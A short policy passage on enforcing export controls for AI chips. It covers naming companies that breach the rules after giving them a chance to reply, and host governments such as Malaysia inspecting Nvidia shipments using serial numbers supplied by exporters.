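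Publishing a breach takes few resources, and banks, insurers and customers may then avoid the company, which adds penalties outside the group's control. It also helps small exporters without their own investigators. But the evidence may come from an informant or an intelligence agency, and the accused company should have a chance to answer before it is named. The group could first send a confidential notice to exporters and lenders, then publish the finding if the company had no good reply within a fixed time.

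None of these penalties recovers a chip that has already reached China. Host governments have a better chance of stopping chips on the way, since they run the ports and can search the buildings, but they often lack the information to do so. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Twenty months later his successor was asking Washington who the importers were. Exporters could give the host customs service the serial numbers and the buyer's name with each licence, and request written permission to inspect in return. The best time to ask is before the first shipment, while the host government is still hoping to get the data centre.
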